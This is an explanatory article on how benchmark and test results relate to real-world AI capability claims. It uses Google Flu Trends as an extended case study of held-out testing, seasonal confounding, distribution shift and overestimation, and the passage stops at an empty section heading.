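# What Google Flu Trends and other big-data failures teach about judging AI capability claims

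## How a test result becomes a claim about the real world

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do some kind of work, such as diagnosing illness or repairing software. People usually infer such claims from benchmarks, which compare systems by scoring them on a fixed set of tasks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and metrics (rules that turn a system's outputs into a number) that stands for some task or ability. Long before today's chatbots, statisticians and engineers were building predictive models and putting them to use because they had done well in tests. Some of those models then failed badly. One was Google Flu Trends, which used web searches to estimate the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness (ILI) and had passed a proper test before it failed.

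### Fitting a model and testing it

A predictive model is a rule that turns inputs into a guess about an outcome. The simplest kind is a straight line. Someone who wants to estimate this week's flu level, y, from the share of web searches that mention fever, x, can write

y = a + b·x

and have a computer find the values of a and b that make the errors smallest over past weeks, for which both x and y are on record. Statisticians call that search fitting, and the past weeks are the training data. A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers where the line has two, but its developers also adjust them to reduce errors on training data.

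Small errors on the training data are weak evidence that a model will predict new data well. A model with enough adjustable numbers can overfit, which means it matches chance patterns in its training data and is then less accurate on new data. For example, a curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten weeks of flu figures and still miss the eleventh by a wide margin. To guard against this, builders usually run a held-out test, in which they set some data aside while they work and then check the finished model on it.

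What such a test establishes is quite precise. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the error on the held-out data as an average:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, n is the number of held-out cases, and ℓ is the penalty for guessing f(xᵢ) when the truth is yᵢ. The tester wants to know R(f), the average penalty over all the cases that the source of the held-out data could produce. R̂ is a good estimate of R if the held-out data are independent of the model, are a random sample from one unchanging source, and include enough cases. Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice.

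Sample size is the easiest of these to check. A model that gets 84 of 100 cases right has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of √(0.84 × 0.16 / 100), about 3.7 percentage points, so its true accuracy could easily be 79% or 89%. With 10,000 cases, the standard error falls to less than half a point. The requirements that the cases be independent and come from an unchanging source cause far more trouble.

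### How a test set loses its independence

Leakage means that information about the answers reaches a model before the test. A model that detects pneumonia from hospital files will look very accurate if the files list the antibiotics that doctors prescribed after the diagnosis. Researchers call it contamination when benchmark items appear in the training data.

Leakage is common even among careful researchers. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) gathered reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 papers. They then reanalyzed studies in one field, civil war prediction, where complex machine-learning models seemed to outperform logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Every paper that claimed this advantage failed to reproduce because of leakage, and the complex models were not substantively better than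 logistic regression. Logistic regression was the baseline, the simple method that a new system has to beat. For a weather forecast, a baseline might be the guess that tomorrow will be like today.

A test can also lose its independence without any answers leaking into the training data. If 1,000 programs answer 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, the best will probably get about 65 right, then about 50 on fresh questions. Inflation from reporting the best of many attempts is called a selection effect. In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) explains how it arises in machine-learning competitions, where teams submit a model, see its score on the held-out data, adjust the model and submit again. Each adjustment makes the model depend a little more on that dataset, so even without cheating, the public score can keep rising while true performance stays the same. *Can we create a 'race to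 the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) extends the warning to choices that hardly look like training, such as setting thresholds or choosing which regions to cover after seeing the test results.

How much damage this does in practice is less clear. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a check on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for years. A team built a new test set by following the original procedure, and well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on it. But the ranking of the models stayed the same, and newer models had smaller drops, whereas growing overfitting would have given them larger ones. The team attributed the drop to slight differences in how it had collected the new pictures. For ImageNet, at least, the ranking of the models was more reliable than their exact scores.

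### What a live test adds

In a live test, the testers record a model's predictions or work before the outcome exists or anyone knows it, so there is no answer to leak. But *fev-bench* (2025), which presents a benchmark for forecasting models, notes that researchers may have to wait months for the outcome, which makes live tests awkward for day-to-day development. Archived data give an answer at once, but they become less reliable as a test over time because, as *TS-Arena* (2025) points out, they can end up in the training data of later forecasting models.

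A live test also exposes a model to data as they arrive. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied a model that predicts which hospital patients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection. On archived records from 2019–20, the model reached an AUROC of 0.778. (AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen infected patient a higher risk than a randomly chosen uninfected one; random guessing scores 0.5.) They then ran the model live on 26,864 hospital stays over the following year, and it scored 0.767, a drop well within the margin of error. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, worsened from 0.163 to 0.189, which was more than the margin of error.

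Ötles and colleagues traced most of the gap to the data supply rather than to changes in patients and care, even though the year in question fell in the middle of a pandemic. Staff may, for instance, enter a patient's vital signs late and backdate them, so the archive shows a reading at an hour when the live system did not yet have it. The model kept nearly all its ability to rank patients, which is mildly encouraging. But the researchers did not show its scores to the clinical staff, so we don't know from this study whether the model would help anyone.

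External validation is a separate safeguard in which people other than the developer test the system on data from another place or time. For example, a hospital might try a vendor's model on its own patients. The data can be archived or live.

### When conditions change

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which people build or test a system and those in which they use it. The two main forms are a change in the mix of inputs and a change in the relation between inputs and outcome.

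An imaginary clinic diagnoses flu in every patient with a fever and in no one else. The table shows the results of this same rule for 100 patients in three situations, next to a baseline that classifies everyone as free of flu.

| Situation | With fever (of whom flu) | Without fever (of whom flu) | Rule correct | Baseline correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 20 (12) | 80 (8) | 84% | 80% |
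| Inputs change | 70 (42) | 30 (3) | 69% | 55% |
| Relation changes | 20 (5) | 80 (8) | 77% | 87% |

When the inputs change, 60% of feverish patients and 10% of the others still have flu, but many more patients have a fever, and the rule is wrong most often about them. When the relation between fever and flu changes, the mix of patients is the same as in the original test, but another virus that causes fever is going round, and only a quarter of feverish patients have flu. The clinic would now do better without the rule. Even in the original test, the rule's 84% accuracy was only four points above the 80% the clinic would get by assuming that nobody has flu.

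*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) sets out the standard way to divide a rise in error between the two causes:

change in error = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

Z₀ and Z₁ are the error rates for each kind of patient before and after the change, and E₀ and E₁ are averages over the old and new mix of patients. The first term applies the old error rates to the new mix, and the second measures the change in the error rates. All 15 points lost in the clinic's second situation come from the first term, and all 7 points lost in the third situation come from the second term.

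Real shifts usually combine a change in the mix of cases with a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. Fitted to people in West Virginia, it was right 70% of the time there and 61% in Maryland. The two kinds of change need different remedies. If only the mix has changed, the builders can often give more weight to the old records that resemble the new population, or collect data on groups they had missed. If the relation has changed, the old records may be useless, and the builders may need new data or new input variables.

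Online services have their own source of shift, called algorithm dynamics. Providers and users make changes to a service, and those changes alter the data it produces. For example, if a shop's website starts suggesting umbrellas, it will log more umbrella searches in dry weather, and a model that predicts rain from those searches will predict it too often.

### Correlation and the size of errors

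Even with perfect data, a score can fail to measure what a user cares about. Suppose the true share of doctor visits for flu over five weeks is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent, and a model estimates 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 percent. The correlation is 1.0, the highest possible, yet every estimate is two points too high, and the first is three times the true value. Correlation measures how closely the two series move together around their own averages, so a constant error does not affect it.

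Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number also leaves correlation unchanged. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Using the Pearson's correlation coefficient as the sole metric* that predictions ten times too high still correlate perfectly with the truth. In an example they constructed with four models, the one with the highest correlation, 0.92, had an average error of 26.6, while the one with the lowest, 0.83, had an average error of 1.28. Correlation can still be useful to a plant breeder who only wants to pick the best plants, because a constant error doesn't change their ranking, although Pan and colleagues would rather score such a model on how many of the top plants it finds. A health service deciding how many beds to open needs predictions of the right size. Researchers in many fields still report correlation as if it measured accuracy, a habit that *Assessing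 the accuracy of predictive models for numerical data* criticises. AUROC ignores scale too, so the hospital model could keep ranking patients well while its probabilities got worse.

### From score to benefit

Specialists in educational testing have worried for decades about the step from score to claim. In *Validation of educational assessments*, Cook and Hatala (2016) explain how the measurement theorist Michael Kane divided this step into four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. For an AI system, these concern the score on the test items, ability on similar tasks, success in ordinary use, and benefit to the user, and each inference can fail in a different way.

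A test score can mislead if the grading covers only part of the work. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) mentions tests that check whether a script runs but ignore the state it leaves the computer in.

Inferring an ability from a test score requires test items that represent that ability. Leakage, selection effects and small samples all weaken this inference, and so does a lack of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use the example of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. They judge it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but find its validity much less clear when people read its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

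A system that does well on a test may still fail in ordinary use because conditions change or because the product differs from the system that was tested. A company may test a bare language model and then sell a product that adds a search tool, a database and a human reviewer. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, recalls that vendors of legal-research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) because the tools drew on trusted databases. Outside researchers tested two of these tools and found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

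Showing that a system benefits people is a further step. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a system's utility as the change in what a person can achieve through using it, calculated as ability after minus ability before. The result depends on what is compared. A student may solve more exercises with an assistant than without one, but be no better at them once the assistant is gone. The paper collects 28 deployments in which good scores did not match real usefulness. These cases show that the gap occurs in several professions, but not how often.

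Reynolds adds that every step from a test result to a real-world claim can be sound and the conclusion can still be wrong. Imagine two AI systems that draft legal memos. Per hundred drafts, system A makes 10 errors and system B makes 50, and the lawyers who review the drafts catch 90% of all the errors. If they caught 90% of each system's errors, 1 would survive from A and 5 from B. But suppose A's errors are mostly missing court cases, which are hard to notice, and the lawyers catch only 5 of the 10. B's errors are mostly invented citations, and the lawyers catch 49 of the 50. The overall catch rate is still 54 out of 60, or 90%, but 5 errors survive from A and 1 from B, so A's final memos contain more errors even though its drafts contained fewer.

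A firm can avoid much of this by measuring finished work in its own setting, which Reynolds thinks is often better. But people who have to accept or reject a capability claim often have only test results, because the evidence from use comes later. So we need to find out which warning signs were visible when each failed claim was made.

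## How Google Flu Trends was built and why it passed its test

In November 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, a free public website that gave daily estimates of flu activity in the United States. Three Google employees, Rajan Patel, Jeremy Ginsberg and Matthew Mohebbi, had taken up the idea in 2007. They spent about a year building and testing the model, according to *Epidemiologists Tackle Influenza with Data* (Friedman, 2013). They described it in the journal *Nature* with colleagues from Google and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Their paper, *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009), became the standard example of what big data could do.

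The CDC already tracked flu through a network of doctors who reported each week what share of their patients had an influenza-like illness. Collecting and publishing those reports took one to two weeks. Google could count searches within about a day, so the team set out to estimate the CDC's figure for the current week before the CDC had it.

### The data and the formula

The team counted how often people in each state typed each of the 50 million most common US search queries, for every week from 2003 to 2008. They counted each exact wording separately, so "indications of flu" and "flu indications" were different queries. They then divided each count by the total number of searches in that state and week, so that growth in Google's overall use would not look like an epidemic.

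The formula that links searches to doctor visits is a straight line on a stretched scale:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, Q is the share of searches related to flu, and ε is the error. The logit of a share p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds. A share of 2%, for example, has odds of 0.02 / 0.98 and a logit of about −3.9. The logit scale keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%. It also means that multiplying the odds of Q by some factor multiplies the estimated odds of P by a related factor. If β₁ were 1 and flu searches rose from 0.1% to 0.2% of all searches, an estimate of 2% of visits would rise to 3.9%.

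A formula with two adjustable numbers can hardly overfit. The danger lay in deciding which searches to count in Q.

### Choosing 45 searches out of 50 million

The team let a computer choose the search terms, using no medical knowledge, rather than asking doctors for a list of likely ones. Patel told Friedman that guessing might have missed some. The computer tried each of the 50 million queries alone as Q in each of the nine regions for which the CDC published figures, which made 450 million models by the team's count.

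The team had 128 weeks of CDC figures for each region, from September 2003 to March 2007. It divided the weeks into four groups of 32, fitted the line to three groups, and calculated the correlation between its estimates for the fourth and the CDC's figures. It repeated this for each group, a method called fourfold cross-validation. Across nine regions, each query had 36 correlations, which the team averaged after applying the Fisher transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)). This transformation gives an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 about five times as much weight as one from 0.50 to 0.55, so the ranking favoured queries with some very close matches.

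The team then decided how many of the top queries to use. They added up the search shares of the top N queries, used the sum as Q, and compared different values of N on the weeks left out of each fit. The model performed best at N = 45, and its performance dropped steeply after the team added query 81, "oscar nominations".

People search for film award nominations and "high school basketball" in winter, though neither has anything to do with flu. The basketball query was in the top 100 but fell below the cut-off, which Ginsberg and colleagues set by how well the model fitted. They classed 19 of the 55 queries below the cut-off as unrelated to influenza, and none of the 45 above it. Many retellings wrongly say that Google Flu Trends relied on the basketball query, or that its engineers spotted it and removed it by hand.

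Priedhorsky, Daughton and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating influenza incidence using search query deceptiveness and generalized ridge regression*, counted six of the 45 queries as only weakly related to flu, such as searches for antibiotics, and judged a third of the top 100 to be weakly related or unrelated. Measured by search volume, the model was mostly counting searches about other winter illnesses. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, a follow-up by Google and CDC staff, put 42% of the volume under complications of influenza (one of the queries was the misspelling "pnumonia"), 16% under related diseases such as strep throat, and 12% under antibiotics. Only 14% of the queries contained the word "flu", and they made up 2% of the volume.

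Google did not publish the list of search terms. Lyn Finelli, who headed flu surveillance at the CDC, gave a reasonable justification in CIDRAP News' *Google uses search data to estimate US flu activity* (2008): people might change how they searched if they knew the terms. But without the list, outsiders could not repeat the work.

### The test and the meaning of 0.97

With the 45 queries chosen, the team fitted one final line to all nine regions, using 9 × 128 = 1,152 data points. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures, ranging from 0.80 to 0.96 across regions. The team then tested the model on 42 later weeks per region, from March 2007 to May 2008, which it had kept out of every earlier step. The average correlation was 0.97, and the lowest in any region was 0.92. The team also compared its estimates with figures from the state of Utah, which it had not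 used for fitting, and found a correlation of 0.90.

The model also had a live test of sorts during the 2007–08 season, when the team ran preliminary versions and sent the results to the CDC every week. On March 3, 2008, for instance, the team estimated that flu in the Mid-Atlantic states had peaked in the eighth week of the year, and the CDC's data later confirmed it. Finelli told CIDRAP News that the two signals had "tracked very, very closely".

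These preliminary versions differed somewhat from the model in the paper. A draft that Google posted at the launch described 53 queries and nine regional formulas, while the published version has 45 queries and one formula. So the team had already seen how earlier versions performed in the season that later served as the held-out test. This made the test less independent than one on a season the team had never seen, but the weekly comparisons probably did little to inflate the score, because the team didn't use that season's data to select queries or fit the model.

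People have often reported the 0.97 correlation as 97% accuracy. Scientific American's *"Google Flu Trends" Found to Be Nearly on Par with CDC* (2010) made a similar mistake when it reported that the system matched the CDC's trends "to within 95 percent". A correlation measures how closely two sets of figures follow a straight-line relationship, not what percentage of the estimates are correct. Its square, here 0.94, is the share of the variation in the CDC's figures that a straight line fitted to the estimates can account for. Because correlation ignores errors of scale, Cook and colleagues also calculated the original model's typical error, which was about 0.6 percentage points of doctor visits from 2003 to early 2009. That is under a tenth of the true figure at the 7% peak of a severe season, but nearly a third of it in a week when the true figure is 2%.

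Ginsberg and colleagues also reported no baseline, such as how well the CDC's latest published figure would have predicted the current week's flu level. Flu levels usually change slowly, so that figure is a decent guess even though it is a week or two old. Yet according to a footnote in the London Review of Books, Google had shown that its tool was as accurate as any existing method.

### How well the best of 50 million can match by luck

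Suppose that none of the 50 million queries had anything to do with flu. A single unrelated series would typically have a correlation with 128 independent flu figures of about 0.09 in either direction. The best of 50 million would do far better, for the same reason that the best of 1,000 coin-tossing programs looks skilled. Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, derived how much better. With p unrelated candidates and n observations, the largest correlation, ignoring its sign, comes close to

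√(1 − p^(−2/(n−2)))

For p = 50 million and n = 128, the power of p is 0.755, and the square root of 1 − 0.755 is just under 0.5. The result depends heavily on n:

| Independent observations | Best correlation among 50 million unrelated series |
|---|---|
| 128 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.99 |

The formula assumes that the observations are independent and that the flu figures follow a bell curve, or have been transformed to do so. The best match can get as high as the formula allows only if the candidates are also independent of each other. Real searches overlap heavily, so 50 million of them are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. But even with only a million independent series, the best correlation on 20 observations would still be about 0.89.

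If the 128 weeks were independent, then, luck alone could not explain correlations of 0.9. But they weren't. A week in the middle of an epidemic tends to follow another bad week, so each new figure adds little information. Statisticians have been correcting for this since a 1935 paper by Bartlett, as *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024) recounts. A common version of the correction, which *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) takes from the oceanographer Chelton and applies to conversations with chatbots, is

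n_eff = n · (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

where n_eff is the effective number of independent observations and ρ is the correlation between each week's value and the previous week's. The formula assumes that the influence of past weeks fades at a steady rate. If ρ is 0.73, then 128 weeks are worth only 20 independent ones, and if it is 0.9, they are worth about 7. As ρ approaches 1, a whole series amounts to a single observation, which is how *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) explains the same problem in weather records.

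Seasonality makes this worse, because the 128 weeks came from just four winters, and flu rose and fell in each of them. Any search that follows the same pattern every year will match all four, however many weeks they contain. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) describes the history of a related problem. Yule described strong correlations between independent time series in 1926, and Phillips showed in 1986 that longer records do not eliminate them when the series wander at random. Flu doesn't wander at random, since it falls every spring, but here too more weeks of data can create false confidence.

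The 45 queries were about illness, which suggests that they were not flukes. Fifty million common searches cover every subject people look up, so lucky matches would have been about recipes and car parts as often as about coughs. The team had left unrelated queries in the pool partly because a list of irrelevant winners would have been evidence that the method did not work. Searches with a real but indirect link to flu were a more serious risk, because they were also common in winter.

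### Why the safeguards were not enough

The team knew that testing so many queries would produce coincidental matches, so among other protections, it required queries to match flu data in nine regions. If the regions had been independent, with 20 effective observations in each, they would have provided 180 observations together, and the best unrelated query would have reached a correlation of only about 0.42 on average. Ginsberg and colleagues made the same argument without the calculation, saying that a random query is much less likely to fit nine regions than one. But winter, the basketball season and the Oscars reach all nine regions at about the same time, so the requirement gave good protection against local coincidences but very little against search patterns shared across the country.

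Cross-validation added little to the test of each query. It can expose overfitting, but a line with only a slope and an intercept can hardly overfit, and changing either number barely affects a correlation. A query's score on the 32 left-out weeks was therefore nearly the same as its plain correlation with flu in those weeks. Since each week was left out in turn, all 128 weeks were used to select the queries.

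How the weeks are divided also matters. If left-out weeks sit next to weeks used for fitting, the test is easy because neighbouring weeks are so alike. The published methods give the size of the four groups but don't explain how the team assigned weeks to them. Bodnar and Salathé's *Validating models for disease detection using twitter* found that small changes in how researchers split the data could greatly change the performance they reported for flu models built from Twitter messages.

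The held-out 2007–08 season was a much better check. Nobody had selected the 45 queries for their fit to that season, so if they had been lucky matches, the correlation would have fallen sharply, but it rose. Cook and colleagues took the similar results on old and new data as a sign that the model was not overfitting, and in the narrow sense they were probably right.

But a search term that only tracks winter could pass this test too. The held-out weeks came from the end of one flu season and all of the next, which was an ordinary winter outbreak. Interest in basketball, for example, presumably rose on schedule that year as well. To tell whether the model was detecting flu or just winter, the team would have needed data from a flu outbreak outside winter or from a winter with little flu, and it had neither. The CDC published no regional figures for the months outside the flu season, so the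 team left those weeks out of the fitting and described its summer estimates as unvalidated. Cook and colleagues later wrote that the five years of data included only seasonal outbreaks, so there was no way to test whether the system could track any other kind.

The held-out score was a good estimate of how the model would perform on more weeks from the same source, but it could not show how the model would perform after a distribution shift.

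The winter of 2003–04, one of the four the team used to fit the model, came closest to an unusual season. Flu arrived early, hit hard and received heavy news coverage. According to DOTmed's *CDC beats google*, a later study compared the estimates with laboratory tests for influenza and found the largest gap in that season. One of the researchers, Ortiz, suggested to Search Engine Land that people probably search differently in abnormal seasons, and that the system might be least accurate when there was a new virus or intense media interest. Ortiz called this a hypothesis, and one odd winter is weak evidence. Still, it was a clue in Google's own training data, and an average over all the weeks would have hidden it.

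Choosing only searches that are clearly about flu would not have solved the problem. Priedhorsky and colleagues fitted five simple models to three seasons of US flu data, each using one search about contagiousness, such as "flu contagious". All five fitted well but then severely overestimated the peaks of the next two seasons. The researchers call this risk deceptiveness, meaning the share of an estimate that rests on coincidence. They also mention that Bodnar and Salathé had found a correlation between flu and Twitter messages about zombies. A model that relied on this correlation might work well until a new zombie film led more people to tweet about zombies.

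### What the designers warned and what others heard

Ginsberg and colleagues were open about these limits. They wrote that the system was not designed to replace traditional surveillance or laboratory diagnosis, and that its data were most useful as a prompt for further investigation. They could not be certain how people would search in a pandemic. Sick people might type the same queries as before, or so many worried healthy people might search that the estimates would be too high. A recall of a popular cold remedy could also cause a false alarm. The draft posted at the launch warned that press coverage of Google Flu Trends might itself change how people searched.

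The CDC's plans fitted this advice. Finelli said that staff would check the website daily or several times a week, discuss any signal with Google, and then alert state and local health departments. Under this plan, a wrong estimate would lead only to a few unnecessary phone calls.

The public heard a bigger promise. Helft (2008) opened *Google Uses Searches to Track Flu's Spread*, the *New York Times* report on the launch, by asking readers to imagine that Google knew before anyone else that an outbreak was putting them at risk. The *Nature* paper then received "adoring press coverage", according to *Forecasting and nowcasting*, part of the digital social research textbook *Bit by Bit*. Other researchers later tracked cholera, kidney stones and mental health in similar ways, often with much weaker results. Santillana (2014) objected that studies with an r² as low as 0.15, which leaves 85%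 of the variation unexplained, had presented their methods as accurate without further validation.

In June 2008, five months before Google Flu Trends launched, the editor Chris Anderson argued in *Wired* magazine that huge datasets were making the scientific method obsolete. "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves," wrote Anderson (2008) in *End of Theory*, adding that scientists could stop looking for models and let algorithms find the patterns. Within days, a Princeton technology-policy blog published a rebuttal, CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008). But Google Flu Trends seemed to support Anderson's argument, because it picked 45 useful searches out of 50 million with no knowledge of medicine.

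Kenneth Cukier, an editor at *The Economist*, and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, an Oxford professor of internet governance, made the fullest version of this case in *The Rise of Big Data* (2013), an essay drawn from their bestselling book. They argued that people should use all the data instead of a sample, accept some messiness in the data, and often settle for correlations without knowing the causes. "Sometimes, we just have to let the data speak," they wrote. Google's flu system was one of their main examples, and they counted its nearly half a billion calculations among its strengths.

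Their argument has some force. A hospital that needs to know whether flu is rising can act on a reliable correlation without understanding why people search for what they do, and no committee of doctors could have tested 50 million queries. But the argument overlooks the shortage of flu data. To estimate the CDC's figure, Google had hundreds of billions of searches but only 128 weeks of CDC data per region to learn from, all from four winters. More searches added candidate queries but no more weeks of CDC data, which made a chance match more likely.

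Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger briefly admitted that the system seemed to have overestimated flu in December 2012, and took this as a reminder that predictions are only probabilities. They were less cautious in their book *Big Data* (Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier, 2013), where they wrote that Google's system had proved more useful and faster than official statistics during the 2009 swine flu crisis. Yet Cook and colleagues had reported two years earlier that the original model badly underestimated that pandemic.

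## How Google Flu Trends went wrong and what explains it

In late April 2009, about five months after Google Flu Trends became public, a new H1N1 influenza virus, soon known as swine flu, caused an outbreak in Queens, New York. The system's designers had no data from this kind of outbreak to test it on. Within days, doctor visits for flu-like illness jumped across much of the United States, but Google's national estimate stayed below the level expected in a season without an epidemic until August.

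### From the missed pandemic to the shutdown

Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared Google's estimates with official figures over ten flu seasons. In the spring wave of 2009, the CDC's national figure for flu-like illness peaked at 2.7% of doctor visits, while Google's estimate peaked at 1.5%. In New York City, which had its worst epidemic of the decade, flu-like illness peaked at 14.3% of emergency-department visits, while Google's estimate for New York State never rose above 1.4%.

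Cook and colleagues calculated a correlation of only 0.29 between Google's estimates and the CDC's figures from late March to early August, down from 0.91 before the pandemic. They left out the two weeks with the heaviest news coverage. Olson and colleagues kept those weeks, began their count in late April, and got an R² (the square of the correlation) of 0.91, or a correlation of about 0.95. The choice of weeks probably explains most of the difference, since the omitted weeks contained the sudden jump in illness, and a few extreme weeks can largely determine a correlation over three months. Even the higher correlation doesn't show that Google's estimates were accurate. In the Mid-Atlantic states, they rose by only about a tenth of a point for each point that the official figure rose.

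Google launched a new version on September 24, 2009. The engineers kept the basic method, added the first months of the pandemic to the training data, and let the computer also choose from less common searches. The new model used about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the old one. Searches for flu symptoms made up 69% of the volume, up from 8% in the old model. For the week of September 20, the new model estimated 4.3%, and the CDC's figure was 4.2%. In *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) worked out that the old model would have estimated 1.5%. They could do this because Google had posted the old model's results online under the wrong label.

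The new model then followed the autumn wave well, estimating a peak of 7.1% when the official figure was 7.7%. Cook and colleagues concluded that both models had performed well before and during the pandemic. That was generous to the old model, because its typical error had tripled over the pandemic months of 2009, from 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points, even though its correlation was still 0.91.

Two mild winters followed, and hardly anyone noticed that the estimates had started to run high. Lazer and colleagues found that Google's figure was above the CDC's in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In the first week of 2012 it was about 65% too high, but there was so little flu that the error was roughly one percentage point.

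The winter of 2012/13 was moderately severe, and this time the error was obvious. Google's estimate peaked at 10.6%, while the CDC's figure peaked at 6.1%. Google's peak also came three weeks late, when the official figure had already fallen to 4.5%, less than half Google's estimate for that week. In Google's own post-mortem, *Google Disease Trends*, Copeland, Romano and colleagues wrote that they cared mainly about when a season started and peaked, and less about its size. But the timing was wrong too. Besides the late peak, Google had signalled the start of the epidemic eight weeks early by Olson and colleagues' measure.

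The weekly R² for that disastrous season was 0.90. Google's curve had the right general shape at almost twice the height. The mismatch shows up more clearly when the comparison covers several seasons at once, because a model that is right one year and far too high the next doesn't lie on a single straight line with the official figures. Olson and colleagues compared R² in the years used for fitting with R² afterwards:

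| Area | Original model, fitting | Original model, afterwards | 2009 update, fitting | 2009 update, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Mid-Atlantic | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| New York | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The original model's drop in New York, from 0.89 to 0.03, is partly due to comparing statewide searches with data from emergency departments in one city. The updated model did better there in live use than in fitting. But nationally both models became much less accurate, and the figures understate the original model's decline because the "afterwards" period includes the 2007–08 season, on which it had passed its held-out test.

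Google changed the model again in 2013, but it still overestimated the following winter's peak. Lazer and colleagues put the overestimate at about 30%, while *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* (Martin, Xu and Yasui, 2014) put it at 9%. Google released a third revision in October 2014, which ran for one season. On August 20, 2015, Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* announced that the company would close the public website and instead supply search data to the CDC and to research groups at Columbia University and Boston Children's Hospital/Harvard. Google did not cite accuracy as a reason.

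### A winter detector

Outsiders have had to explain these failures without seeing the queries, so only Google could check most of the explanations directly. Google had some reason to keep the queries secret. Copeland and colleagues recall that when the *New York Times* printed one of the real search terms in its story on the launch, traffic on that term rose immediately.

Lazer's team blamed "big data hubris", the often unspoken assumption that big data can replace traditional data collection and analysis rather than supplement them. The team thought that choosing among 50 million searches with so little flu data had produced a model that was "part flu detector, part winter detector", which failed when flu came in spring.

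The best evidence for this comes from Cook and colleagues, who had access to the queries. They estimated flu levels from one search term at a time. Before the 2009 pandemic, estimates from "symptoms of flu", "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" all followed the CDC's figures closely. During the pandemic, "symptoms of flu" still did, but the bronchitis and pneumonia searches gave estimates that were much too low. Searches about flu complications and their symptoms made up nearly half of the original model's search volume, and their link with flu weakened during the pandemic.

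The reason it weakened is less clear. The new virus may have caused different complications, or people may search differently when they fall ill in summer. Cook and colleagues also suggest that in the first weeks people with fairly mild symptoms were quicker to see a doctor, which would have raised the CDC's figure without a matching rise in searches. The model also could not be trained on the obvious new search term, "swine flu", because nobody had been typing it in earlier seasons.

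Other evidence that Google Flu Trends was detecting winter is circumstantial. For *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn* (2014), Santillana, Zhang and colleagues used Google Correlate, a public tool that found searches whose popularity matched a given series of numbers. They asked it for the 100 searches that best matched the CDC's flu figures up to March 2009. The results included "harlem globetrotters", "nj wrestling", "spring break dates" and "vegas shows march". These were not Google Flu Trends' own queries, and Correlate matched national figures, while Google's engineers had used regional ones. Still, the list shows how easily a purely statistical search picks up terms tied to the American sports calendar.

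None of this explains the overestimate in 2012/13. A model that tracked winter rather than flu would have produced an ordinary winter estimate, which would have been too low for a bad season if anything. The updated model also relied much less on searches about complications and much more on searches about flu itself. Something must have made people search more per doctor visit.

### News coverage

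Copeland and colleagues thought that news reports of a bad flu season in 2012/13 had worried healthy people, who then looked up symptoms they did not have. Google had built "spike detectors" to remove sudden bursts of searching from the data. In the engineers' experience, most bursts caused by news lasted three to seven days, so the detectors were not designed for extra searching that went on all season, as it did that year.

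The explanation is plausible, and its authors could see which queries had surged, but they published little evidence for it. Their main evidence is a chart of news volume and prediction error, labelled as covering 2004 to 2013. Lazer and colleagues pointed out that the news line seems to begin only in 2010, so it leaves out the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu pandemic, both of which received enormous coverage. Google also did not say where the news figures came from.

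Lazer's team also objected that the 2009 model had coped with both the bird flu and swine flu panics, but its training data included the first of these and the early months of the second. An automated process had selected queries that tracked doctor visits during those periods, so the model's good results there are weak evidence of how it would handle a new panic. Its performance in autumn 2009 is better evidence, because it was running live by then and did well.

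A stronger objection is that the overestimates began in the mild season of 2011/12, well before the news coverage that Google blamed. That coverage may have turned a moderate error into a huge one in January 2013, but it can't easily explain two years of estimates that were nearly always too high.

### Changes to the search engine

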